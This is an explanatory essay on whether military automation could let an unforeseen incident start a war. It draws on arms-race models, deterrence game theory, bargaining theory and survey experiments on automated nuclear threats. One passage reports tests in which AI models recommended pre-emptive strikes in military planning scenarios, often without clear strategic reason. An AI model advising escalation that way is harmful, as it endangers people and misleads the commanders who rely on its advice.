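# Automated decision-making and the risk that an unexpected event starts a war

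## The argument and its terms

Military automation is the use of machines and software to do work that soldiers, officers or political leaders once did. It is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces self-guiding weapons back to the Second World War, when navies fired torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. An automated decision system is software that uses the data it receives to select, recommend or carry out an action. Such systems aim guns, and since the war their use has spread up the chain of command to sorting intelligence and proposing responses.

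Some writers on AI risk think this could help to start a war that no government planned. Put together, their reasoning makes a chain of four claims:

1. Connections between states carry a shock from one state to others.
2. Aggressive postures make each side expect the worst, so that it takes an ambiguous event for an attack.
3. Automated systems shorten the time for human judgement, or remove the judgement altogether.
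4. Where all of this holds, peace lasts only until some unforeseen event ends it.

Each of the four claims has defenders, but none of the writers discussed below makes all four, and they contradict each other on the first. The full argument combines claims from different writers, and evidence for one claim does little to support the next.

### Fragile peace and unplanned war

An equilibrium is a situation in which no side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Everybody can dislike an equilibrium and still be stuck in it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes military leaders who would all prefer less automation but automate anyway because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

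In an unstable equilibrium, any small disturbance grows, as with a pencil standing on its point. A fragile equilibrium absorbs small disturbances but fails when one exceeds a certain size, as a parked bicycle falls over only if it is pushed hard enough. The peace in the fourth claim is better described as fragile, because aircraft stray over borders and radars give false readings, and a strictly unstable peace would not survive the first such incident.

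Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, comes closest to stating the fourth claim. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI wear down the resilience of economies, political systems and other institutions until a modest disturbance causes a collapse. In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents after years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses. Markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack is the trigger, meaning the event that sets off a war, as distinct from the conditions that made the war possible. Kasirzadeh presents the example and the hypothesis as a thought experiment and asks for simulations to refine it. She does not estimate how much resilience must be lost before a collapse becomes possible, or how large a disturbance would then cause one.

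An accidental war starts from a malfunction, a false warning or an act that no leader authorised. The world came close to one on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. If he had believed it and his superiors had fired, the war would have been accidental even though people gave every order.

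Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act affects the other side in a way nobody foresaw. In October 1962, American warships near Cuba dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew was out of radio contact and did not know whether war had already begun. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it.

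A deliberate war is one that a government knowingly chooses, for instance to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, ask whether China or the United States might strike the other's data centres rather than let it be first to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They see reasons to doubt this, because both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they do not rule it out, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 rather than let a rival gain an advantage.

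The four claims are about accidental war and inadvertent escalation. Deliberate war is relevant mostly as a rival explanation. If a government had already decided to attack and was waiting for an excuse, the incident that preceded the war was a pretext, and automation explains little of why the war began.

Fear of a deliberate attack can still contribute to an unplanned war if crisis stability is low. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. When it is low, a government that wants peace may attack anyway because waiting looks worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear need not be justified. A state that wrongly believes its rival can find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers may be just as quick to strike first as one whose fear is justified.

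### Who argues what, and on what evidence

Most of the writing concerns the third claim, about automation. Clarke and Whittlestone gave an early version in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022). They worried that competition would push armed forces to automate too soon, and they distinguished mistakes at the scene of a conflict, such as border-patrol machines accidentally firing on one another, from mistakes far behind it, such as a planning system wrongly warning of imminent attack. They thought that keeping people involved would not solve the problem, because automation also makes military decisions faster and more complicated. The paper surveys other people's arguments and presents no new data. Its open questions include which military decisions states are likely to automate and what mistakes would follow, which is much of what one would need to know to judge the claim.

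A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues described a mechanism. AI speeds up combat until people cannot keep up, so commanders hand over more decisions, which speeds up combat further. This loop leads to automatic retaliation, a response to attack that a state fixes in advance and that needs little or no further human decision. If two adversaries both adopt it, a false alarm on one side triggers a real attack, and the other side retaliates. They call the result a flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms turned ordinary market movements into a collapse within minutes.

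Their evidence is that crash, Petrov's false alarm, and MonsterMind, a cyber-defence system of the US National Security Agency revealed by a leak in 2014. MonsterMind was meant to detect and block attacks by itself, and striking back without human involvement was suggested as a future capability. In none of these cases did two military systems escalate against each other. Petrov's night is good evidence that warning systems fail and that a person can catch the failure, but it does not show whether any state would give his job to a machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument with the same stock-market analogy, and adds tests in which AI models recommended pre-emptive strikes in military planning scenarios, often without a clear strategic reason.

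A fictional scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) illustrates the second claim, about aggression. The paper sketches ways in which AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In this scenario, millions of drones guard the borders between hostile states, and programmers have hard-coded the "red lines" that make the drones attack. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten the rules. Then someone crosses a line, the drones hit back, the counterattack crosses a deeper line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a global war. Leaders who try to reverse the escalation run into technical difficulty and look weak to their own public.

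Critch and Tsimerman wrote the scenario for readers who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they give no evidence that any state has written such rules or would. The scenario depends heavily on the automated counterattacks being "overly zealous", because the exchange would die down if each reply were milder than the attack before it.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, make a related argument from research on international relations. They see three dangers in a race for advanced AI: being overtaken by a rival, war, and losing control of the AI itself. They argue that a race could lead to war because it leaves less time to decide in a crisis, increases the fear of a disarming first strike, and makes the balance of power harder to judge. Nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, so two governments might each go to war believing they would win. They also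 report opposing arguments, including that AI might be less prone than people to misperception and might help to monitor arms-control agreements. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Much of the paper deals with AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so it applies less directly to the software that armed forces use now.

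The disagreement over the first claim, about connections, is more fundamental. Kasirzadeh's collapse requires dense connections, because they let one failure set off others. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the danger comes from weakening connections, as automation makes states self-sufficient, trade shrinks, and each government comes to regard the others as expendable. Older network models of war also differ. *War* (2014) models each government's choice for or against war as a response to other governments' choices, so a local decision can cascade into a general war. *Decoding the International System* (2015) links growing connectivity to occasional smaller wars but assumes that tighter links between great powers make wars among them rarer. Both works assume, rather than measure, how connections affect the decision to fight.

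The word "connections" is part of the problem, because it covers several different things. Trade gives a government a reason for restraint, an alliance may oblige it to join a fight, and a shared computer network can spread a fault that nobody intended. There is no reason to expect all of these to affect the risk of war in the same way.

### Where automation enters

Automation can enter a military decision through weapons that respond, through warning and intelligence systems that inform, or through AI advisers that recommend.

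When a weapon responds automatically, a person makes the decision in advance, by setting its rules, and cannot take account of the circumstances at the time. One example is the close-in weapon system, a ship's last-ditch gun against incoming missiles, which can operate fully autonomously. According to Maas and colleagues, dozens of countries have used such guns for years. Hendrycks and colleagues add a drone that attacked retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, probably the first use of a fully autonomous drone in battle. Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to construct a plausible scenario in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues, who define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, think it unlikely in the near term because of the weapons' cost and the number a state could produce. They see far more danger in the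 interaction between AI and nuclear weapons.

Warning and intelligence systems shape what leaders believe is happening but do not fire weapons themselves. They typically fail by reporting an attack that is not happening or by missing one that is. People who receive a false report may reason well from it and still start a war.

AI advisers, which armed forces call decision support systems, go a step further and propose what to do. Some of the newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text, answers questions and can act as an adviser or agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reproduces a still from a promotional video in which the company Palantir demonstrates an LLM-based planner for use in battle. A commander still has the last word, at least formally, but people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation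 bias. This bias also affects the use of warning systems, and because of it, having a person in the process does not prove that anyone exercised judgement.

Many decision support systems are already active in military missions, according to Garcia (2026) in the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. Three years earlier, Maas and colleagues described most near-term uses as fairly mundane, in logistics and training. Garcia treats AI in nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term risk and documents no case of software with authority to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" is an older precedent, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a system for automating launch decisions. Several nations have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would do so. Outsiders can check little of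 this because, as Garcia says, states guard their AI capabilities closely. It is even harder to see how much authority an officer gives a program in practice.

### What would count as evidence

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, show one way to take such a chain apart. They ask how smaller wars could grow into a war between great powers, and they multiply four quantities:

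P = R(war) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

R(war) is the rate at which smaller wars occur, R(involvement) is the chance that great powers enter on opposing sides, R(escalation) is the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and R(de-escalation) is the chance that someone relieves the pressure in time. The paper presents the product as a probability given that a smaller war has occurred, but because R(war) is a rate, the product is more like an expected number of great-power wars per year. The paper assigns no values to the terms and warns that its judgements concern the direction of each effect, not its size.

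If each of the four claims had a probability of one half, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. If each had a probability of nine in ten, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time. Small disagreements about single claims therefore make a large difference to the total. Each probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims hold, because the claims are plainly related. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story, leaders hand over control because tensions are already rising. Estimating the probabilities of hostility and automation separately, and then multiplying them, would make the combination look less likely than it is.

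| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Connections carry a shock | Outside states join local wars more often where alliances or rival patrons tie them in, after allowing for distance and old enmities | Closely tied states stay out more often, or hold their allies back |
| Aggressive postures make each side expect the worst | In real crises and war games, an incident draws a harsher reply when threats or alerts came before it | Threats make the other side back down |
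| Automation shortens or removes judgement | People with machine advice or little time miss more planted errors; one automatic response sets off another in the field | People go on catching the errors, or the machines raise fewer false alarms than people do |
| The resulting peace is fragile | Incidents of similar size lead to fighting more often where the other conditions hold | Incidents go on passing without war as automation spreads |

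The last row is the hardest to fill because great-power wars are so rare. Kempkey and colleagues put the Cold War's base rate for escalation from proxy war to great-power war at zero (a count that depends on leaving out Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought each other). They attribute the zero to constant and sometimes barely successful management: the superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, kept some distance from their proxies and recognised the same nuclear red lines. A sceptic can take the same zero as a sign that peace between nuclear powers is unlikely to break down. Counting wars will not settle this disagreement, but the record of incidents might, if it shows what stopped each one. If incidents stopped because somebody had time to think, automation threatens what kept the peace, whereas faster software changes less if they stopped because of fear of nuclear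 war.

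## How a standoff becomes unstable

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, applied similar methods to the causes of war. He thought that fixed traditions and mechanical instincts drive people to fight, and he described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations simple enough to solve by hand. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) extends these equations to countries that react after a delay, which makes the equations useful for studying what automation would change.

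### Richardson's equations

Let x and y stand for the armaments of two countries. In Richardson's model they change as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which the first country adds to its armaments. The coefficient k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's weapons, and a measures how strongly the cost of its existing weapons restrains it. The last term, g, is a grievance that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. The letters l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g. Neither country in the model plans ahead or negotiates. The equations describe armaments but not fighting, so the step from runaway armament to war is a separate assumption.

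If the rival froze its armaments at y, the first country would stop arming at x = (ky + g)/a. One extra weapon on the rival's side therefore leads, in the end, to k/a extra weapons on the first country's side, and each of those leads to l/b more on the rival's side. One trip round this loop multiplies a disturbance by kl/ab. If that number is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies away. If it is above 1, each round is larger. The equilibrium is therefore stable when

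ab > kl

which means that the two countries' restraint outweighs their reactions to each other.

The full solution gives the same condition. If u and v measure how far each country is from equilibrium, the grievance terms cancel, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. The solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both values of λ are negative when ab is greater than kl. When ab is less than kl, one value is positive, and almost any disturbance eventually grows.

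Suppose the two countries are alike, with restraint a = b = 1 and equal reactions, k = l. A disturbance u that raises both sides' armaments equally then follows du/dt = (k − 1)u. It halves in about 3.5 units of time if k = 0.8, and doubles in the same time if k = 1.2. A unit is the time in which restraint alone would remove nearly two-thirds of an excess, which could well be years for warships or missiles.

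Grievance affects how heavily armed the two countries are when they settle, but it is not part of the stability condition. With g = h = 1, they settle at 2 units of armament each if k is 0.5, at 5 if k is 0.8 and at 20 if k is 0.95. Two countries that hate each other can therefore remain in a stable but expensive standoff. Even without any grievance, countries will race if their reactions are strong enough and something sets them off.

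### What a delay changes

Real governments do not react at once. Analysts have to notice what the rival is doing, parliaments have to argue about it, and factories have to build the reply. Suppose the reaction comes five units of time late, while cost restrains each side immediately. At k = 1.2, a shared disturbance follows

du/dt = 1.2u(t − 5) − u(t)

Putting e^(λt) into this equation gives λ = 1.2e^(−5λ) − 1. The positive solution is about 0.030, so the disturbance now doubles about every 23 time units.

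| Reaction strength | No delay | Reaction five units late |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | Halves in about 3.5 units | Halves in about 19 units |
| k = 1.2 | Doubles in about 3.5 units | Doubles in about 23 units |

Delay slows both the growth of an unstable rivalry and the recovery of a stable one. As long as only the reaction is delayed, the condition for instability remains ab > kl, however long the delay. Removing human delay therefore speeds up an unstable rivalry but does not by itself make a stable one unstable. Speed still matters outside the equations, because people have far more chances to stop a race that doubles every 23 time units than one that doubles every 3.5.

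The result changes if restraint is delayed too, as in a version of the model that W. W. Hill proposed in 1978 and Faria and Martynyuk study. A rivalry that would be stable without the delay, because ab is greater than kl, can become unstable once the delay passes a threshold. For two identical countries, their formula gives a threshold of π/(2(a + k)), or about 0.87 units of time when k = 0.8 and a = 1. Hill had put the threshold three times too high. Beyond it, the two sides' armaments swing in opposite directions, and the swings grow because each side is correcting for a situation that has already passed. In this version a faster response makes peace more stable, contrary to the argument that automation is dangerous because it speeds up responses.

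Which version applies depends on what the machines speed up. A program that raises and lowers an alert equally fast shortens both delays, but one that raises the alert at once and leaves standing down to a committee shortens only the delay in reacting. In the second case, with k = 0.8, instant reactions and restraint delayed by five time units, a shared disturbance grows about 55-fold before any restraint begins.

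Faria and Martynyuk also find that, once delay has upset the balance, the outcome depends on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. If it levels off, the two countries can end up in a lasting cycle of build-up and relaxation. If it grows faster and faster, a technical failure or a provocation can push them into escalation without limit. These are mathematical results with a political interpretation, and nobody has measured how hostility grows with the number of missiles.

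### The reciprocal fear of attack

In Richardson's model, countries drift without anyone choosing to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling studied that choice in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asking whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

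A small game in which two states each choose whether to wait or strike illustrates the problem. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 4 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 3 | 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, so neither side has a reason to attack a rival who will certainly wait. Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Waiting is better when p is below 1/3.

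If new weapons raise the value of striking first from 3 to 3.8, each state can tolerate only a 1/11 (9 per cent) chance that the other will strike, down from 33 per cent. Crisis stability has fallen, even though peace is still worth 4 and both states still prefer it to every other outcome.

The game has three equilibria. In one, both states wait, and in another, both strike. In the third, each state expects the other to strike with a probability of exactly 1/3 and is therefore indifferent between waiting and striking. This tipping point is unstable because any small rise in fear makes both states prefer to strike, and any small fall makes both prefer to wait. Mutual waiting is fragile because it holds only while each state puts the chance of a strike below 1/3.

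As the advantage of striking first grows, a smaller disturbance is enough to tip a standoff into war. Mutual waiting becomes unstable in the strict sense only when striking first is as good as peace, because then the slightest fear of being attacked makes it worthwhile to attack.

Schelling found that rational players' fear of each other does not escalate by itself, though he had expected it to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, accident or a mistake. In his example, which uses somewhat different payoffs, both sides wait if each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, both attack. There is no intermediate outcome, and worrying about the other side's worry adds nothing, because both sides can see whether the original risk is large enough to justify a strike.

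Fear builds up if people act out of nervousness. If a householder facing a burglar becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, and the burglar sees this and grows more frightened too, the danger can keep rising.

Schelling also showed how calm, rational governments could reach the same result. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A government that fears an attack will demand less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to demand less evidence too. In Schelling's model, this process settles down if the product of the two sides' reactions is below 1 and can keep escalating if it is not. This is Richardson's condition applied to the sensitivity of alarms instead of the number of weapons.

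Even if the process settles, both sides end up worse off than they need to be. Schelling considers two governments that have equal risks of deliberate attack and must have identical warning systems. He shows that they would do best with no warning systems, as long as a successful surprise attack was worth less than peace. They would lose some protection against surprise but gain more by avoiding false alarms. But neither government can check how much evidence the other requires before it responds, even when that threshold is set in software, so they would struggle to enforce any agreement on it.

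### Why reactions grow stronger

Richardson's model takes k and l as given, but the political scientist Robert Jervis offered an explanation of why they rise. In the security dilemma, a state that arms for its own protection makes its neighbours less safe, because they cannot be sure what the weapons are for. In the spiral model that follows from it, the neighbours arm in reply, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid.

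The dilemma is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Both conditions make a given build-up look more threatening, which means a higher k in Richardson's model. Military software is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since a program that finds targets can serve either an invading army or a defending one.

In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) model the spiral as a game in which each state decides whether to mobilise before deciding whether to attack. Only a state that has mobilised can attack, so staying unmobilised proves peaceful intentions but leaves a state open to attack. If states that want war in any case are rare enough, the leaders most averse to war accept that risk and do not mobilise. Leaders who are only moderately averse mobilise as a precaution. When two such leaders face each other,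 each sees the other mobilise and both attack, though both would have preferred peace.

The opposite diagnosis is that the rival wants to expand. If so, firm reactions keep the peace, and a government that lowers its k makes an attack more likely. The two situations look alike from outside, which is largely why the dilemma is hard to escape.

### Connections, aggression and automation in the models

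The three conditions in the argument about fragile peace enter the models at different places.

| | In Richardson's equations | In the waiting game |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | More rivals to react to, but trade may strengthen restraint | More ways for an outsider to raise the fear of attack |
| Aggression | Greater grievance, and stronger reactions if it alarms the other side | A higher estimated chance that the rival strikes |
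| Automation | Shorter delays, and stronger or weaker reactions depending on the rules | Possibly a larger reward for striking first, and an added chance of striking by mistake |

More connections between states can turn a stable standoff into an arms race. Suppose each state reacts to each of the others with strength 0.4, and restraint is 1. Three states are stable, because each faces two rivals and its reactions add up to 0.8. Adding a fourth state raises the total to 1.2 and starts a race, even though no state reacts to any rival more strongly than before. Connections that make governments less afraid of one another, or make arms more expensive, make a race less likely. In a note, Schelling describes another danger of a crowded world, identified by the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns. A third party could deliberately start a war between two suspicious rivals by staging an act whose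 author they cannot identify.

The effect of hostility on stability depends on whether it changes how a rival reacts or only how heavily the rival arms. A standing grudge raises the level of armament but does not change the condition for stability. Threats can make the standoff unstable if they persuade the other side to react more strongly. In the waiting game, even a grudge can do this if it raises the estimated chance of attack past the limit.

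Automation is the hardest of the three to place because it can affect several parameters at once. The delay calculation gives little support to the idea that speed alone makes peace unstable. The case is stronger that automated forces raise the reward for striking first or add strikes that nobody ordered. Automated rules also fix the strength of the reaction in advance. The overzealous counterattacks in Critch and Tsimerman's fictional war amount to a reaction strength above 1 written into software. But a machine would also follow a milder rule more reliably than an angry general would.

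Schelling gives a further reason why automation might keep the peace. Few rivals would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over a minor provocation, but they might well believe that a crisis could lead to war through panic, a false alarm or a machine that nobody can stop. Schelling imagines a device that spins a roulette wheel once a day until the other side gives in, and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. He notes that the more automatic such a device is, the less reason an opponent has to test whether its owner will back down. States may therefore start fewer crises if they fear being unable to control them.

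The device only works if the rival knows about it, but states keep their military software secret. A period without war is also weak evidence about the risk. Schelling compares a government that gets through one crisis without war to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette.

### Why rivals might settle instead

None of these models lets the two sides make a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this leaves out the most important question, which is why the two sides did not find an agreement that both preferred to fighting. Such an agreement should exist because both sides lose something by fighting.

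Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory. In general, if state A wins with probability p and the costs are c(A) and c(B), both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c(A) and p + c(B), a range that widens as either side's costs rise.

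An advantage in striking first reduces that room. If A's chance of winning is p(f) when it attacks first and p(s) when it is attacked, its share now has to lie between p(f) − c(A) and p(s) + c(B). If attacking first raises either side's chances from 50 to 55 per cent, the range in the example shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55. At 60 per cent it closes. Both states would still be better off with a deal than with a war, but each would do better by breaking the deal and attacking first. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

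Fearon criticises the usual version of the spiral model. If a state arms and frightens its neighbour into attacking, it either foresaw the attack or miscalculated. If it miscalculated, the model's proponents have to explain why the two governments did not clear up the misunderstanding. He thinks a game like the one above, in which each side would attack only for fear of the other, "would seem easily resolved by communication". He also cites Robert Powell's argument, against Schelling, that rational adversaries do not fall into a reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

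One of the two main reasons Fearon accepts for why rational states might still fail to agree is that each knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a better plan than the Russians realised. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing the plan would have spoiled it. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument when they worry that two governments might each expect to win an AI-assisted war. Software may make the problem worse, since a state that demonstrates how its cyberweapon works also shows the victim what to repair.

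The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, as with the gunslingers, or with a rising state that cannot convincingly promise to limit its demands once it is strong. Fearon allows that some disputes might be over things that can't be divided, though he finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really problems of trust.

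Baliga and Sjöström argue that fear alone can cause a war. In what they call the Hobbesian trap, each side knows how much it would lose by attacking but not how much the other would, and there is a small chance that the other would attack in any case. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent. Leaders who cannot tolerate that much risk strike first. Their rivals know this and now face a risk of perhaps 10 per cent, which leads some slightly calmer leaders to strike first too, and the risk rises again. Under certain assumptions every leader ends up attacking, even those who would have preferred mutual peace. Uncertainty about the other side drives this cascade. Schelling excluded that uncertainty from his basic game by making the risks known to both sides.

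Talking can sometimes stop the cascade, though less easily than Fearon suggests. In another version of the game, each side can send a friendly or a tough message before acting. Determined attackers send friendly messages because they want the other side to relax. Moderately fearful leaders send tough ones, which lets them find out what the other side will do and match it. Because these leaders don't send friendly messages, the leaders most averse to war can risk trusting one. This fails if determined attackers are common or if nobody is very averse to war. If each side alone knows its own military strength and war is not too costly, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, even with enforceable treaties.

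### The evidence from real rivalries

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. Spending rose faster the higher it already was, as the equations predict when kl exceeds ab. But five annual totals are very little data, and the two alliances might have been responding to something besides each other. Later attempts to fit the equations to other rivalries have had mixed results, and scholars still disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. Annual budgets can't be used to measure reactions that take minutes, so evidence for a high k in an automated standoff has to come from other sources.

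The outbreak of war in 1914 is the usual example of reciprocal fear. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who believed that each power mobilised and attacked mainly because it feared that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow. They also cite the historian Fritz Fischer, who thought Germany was pursuing territory and commercial power. Fearon takes a position between the two. He notes that European leaders had for years held extreme views about the advantage of striking first without going to war, and that the advantage worried them only late in the crisis. He thinks it left less room for agreement, which made other problems harder to solve. If he is right, faster weapons would be more likely to turn an existing dispute into a war than to start one between states with nothing to fight over.

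Some smaller wars fit the spiral better. In the 1750s France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley to stake their claims. Local commanders clashed, although one historian judges that neither government wanted to fight. China and India moved troops into disputed border areas before their war of 1962, and incidents followed because they had not agreed where the border was. Both wars grew out of a real dispute and deliberate forward moves, so they are cases of inadvertent escalation.

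Fearon thinks that fear of a rival's future strength has caused more wars than fear of an immediate attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to keep a rival from growing stronger. Such a war is deliberate, and more time to think would not necessarily prevent it.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, questions how much any of these theories can explain. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Explaining one particular war would then be like explaining why a coin landed heads. This is consistent with the claim that an unforeseen event could end a fragile peace, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because a single war, or a single crisis that ended without one, is weak evidence of how close the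 tipping point was.

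## Aggressive behaviour in states and in AI advisers

Governments make threats because they expect their rivals to give way. But according to the argument about fragile peace, threats make rivals expect the worst and react more strongly to the next incident. A single threat can have both effects, so evidence that threats work doesn't show that they are safe. The government making the threat can put an AI system in charge of carrying it out, and the government receiving it can ask an AI system how to respond.

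### Brinkmanship

Schelling's roulette wheel, with its daily chance of total war, is an extreme form of brinkmanship. A government that practises brinkmanship takes steps that make war more likely and keeps the danger high until the other side gives in, rather than threatening a deliberate attack. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip.

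Suppose a threatened government counts giving in as a loss of 1 and a nuclear war as a loss of 100. It should give in if it believes that holding out carries more than a 1 per cent risk of war. The government making the threat runs the same risk, so the side that can tolerate more danger has the advantage. If each contest carries a 2 per cent risk of war, a series of ten carries a risk of about 18 per cent.

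Schelling also described threats that depend on commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in full view, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Governments do something similar when they make public threats that would be humiliating to drop, or give junior commanders the authority to launch. But a person still has to decide to fire, and might not. A computer programmed to launch when its sensors detect a forbidden act removes that decision. Because sensors make mistakes, it also leaves something to chance, as the computer could launch in error.

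Historians and political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond deterring an attack on one's own country. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes both views. Sceptics point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India did not. Others reply that leaders can make such threats believable by running risks. Russia's threats over Ukraine could support either view. Russia has not carried them out, but American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

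### Threats backed by a machine

No state has openly used an automated launch system to extort concessions, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Participants first read a version in which he leaves the consequences vague, then one in which he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of either act. Some participants read that Putin keeps the final decision, while others read that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In the automated version, British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched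 on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. After the vague threat, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation strengthened the effect. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the machine was in control than when Putin was. With the machine in control, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent with Putin in control. Greater belief that Russia would launch explained just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to defy the threat, so people may also have been reacting to the machine in other ways.

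The 12-point figure comes from the first experiment, which used the wording most likely to produce such an effect. Participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which left no room for an override. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this statement from the second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public, and the third, with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). They report that all three experiments give some support to the idea that automation makes threats more credible or more effective, but call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

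Members of the public also thought the automated system more likely to launch by mistake. The experiment found no such difference among MPs, but it included only 117 of them and could have missed a modest one. For the public, the automated threat may therefore have worked partly through fear of an accident, as in Schelling's example of the mountaineer. Any extra credibility it had with MPs more probably came from the threatening side's inability to back down. That would be worrying if it held in a real crisis, because the people deciding whether to defy the threat would be giving too little weight to the chance that the machine might fire anyway.

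In the experiments, explicit threats also had the harmful effect that the fragile-peace argument predicts. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. In Richardson's terms, the threat produced some restraint in the present crisis but a stronger reaction, a higher k, in the years after it. Automating the threat did not measurably add to this backlash in the first experiment, perhaps because alarm was already so high that it could rise little further. A government that had already decided to make a nuclear threat might therefore see an advantage in automating it and no extra political disadvantage.

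A state would still have to convince its rival that the system existed and was switched on. In the experiments, researchers told participants this. Even the Soviet Dead Hand did not go as far as the system Putin announces in the story. If its sensors registered a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

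### Language models as national leaders

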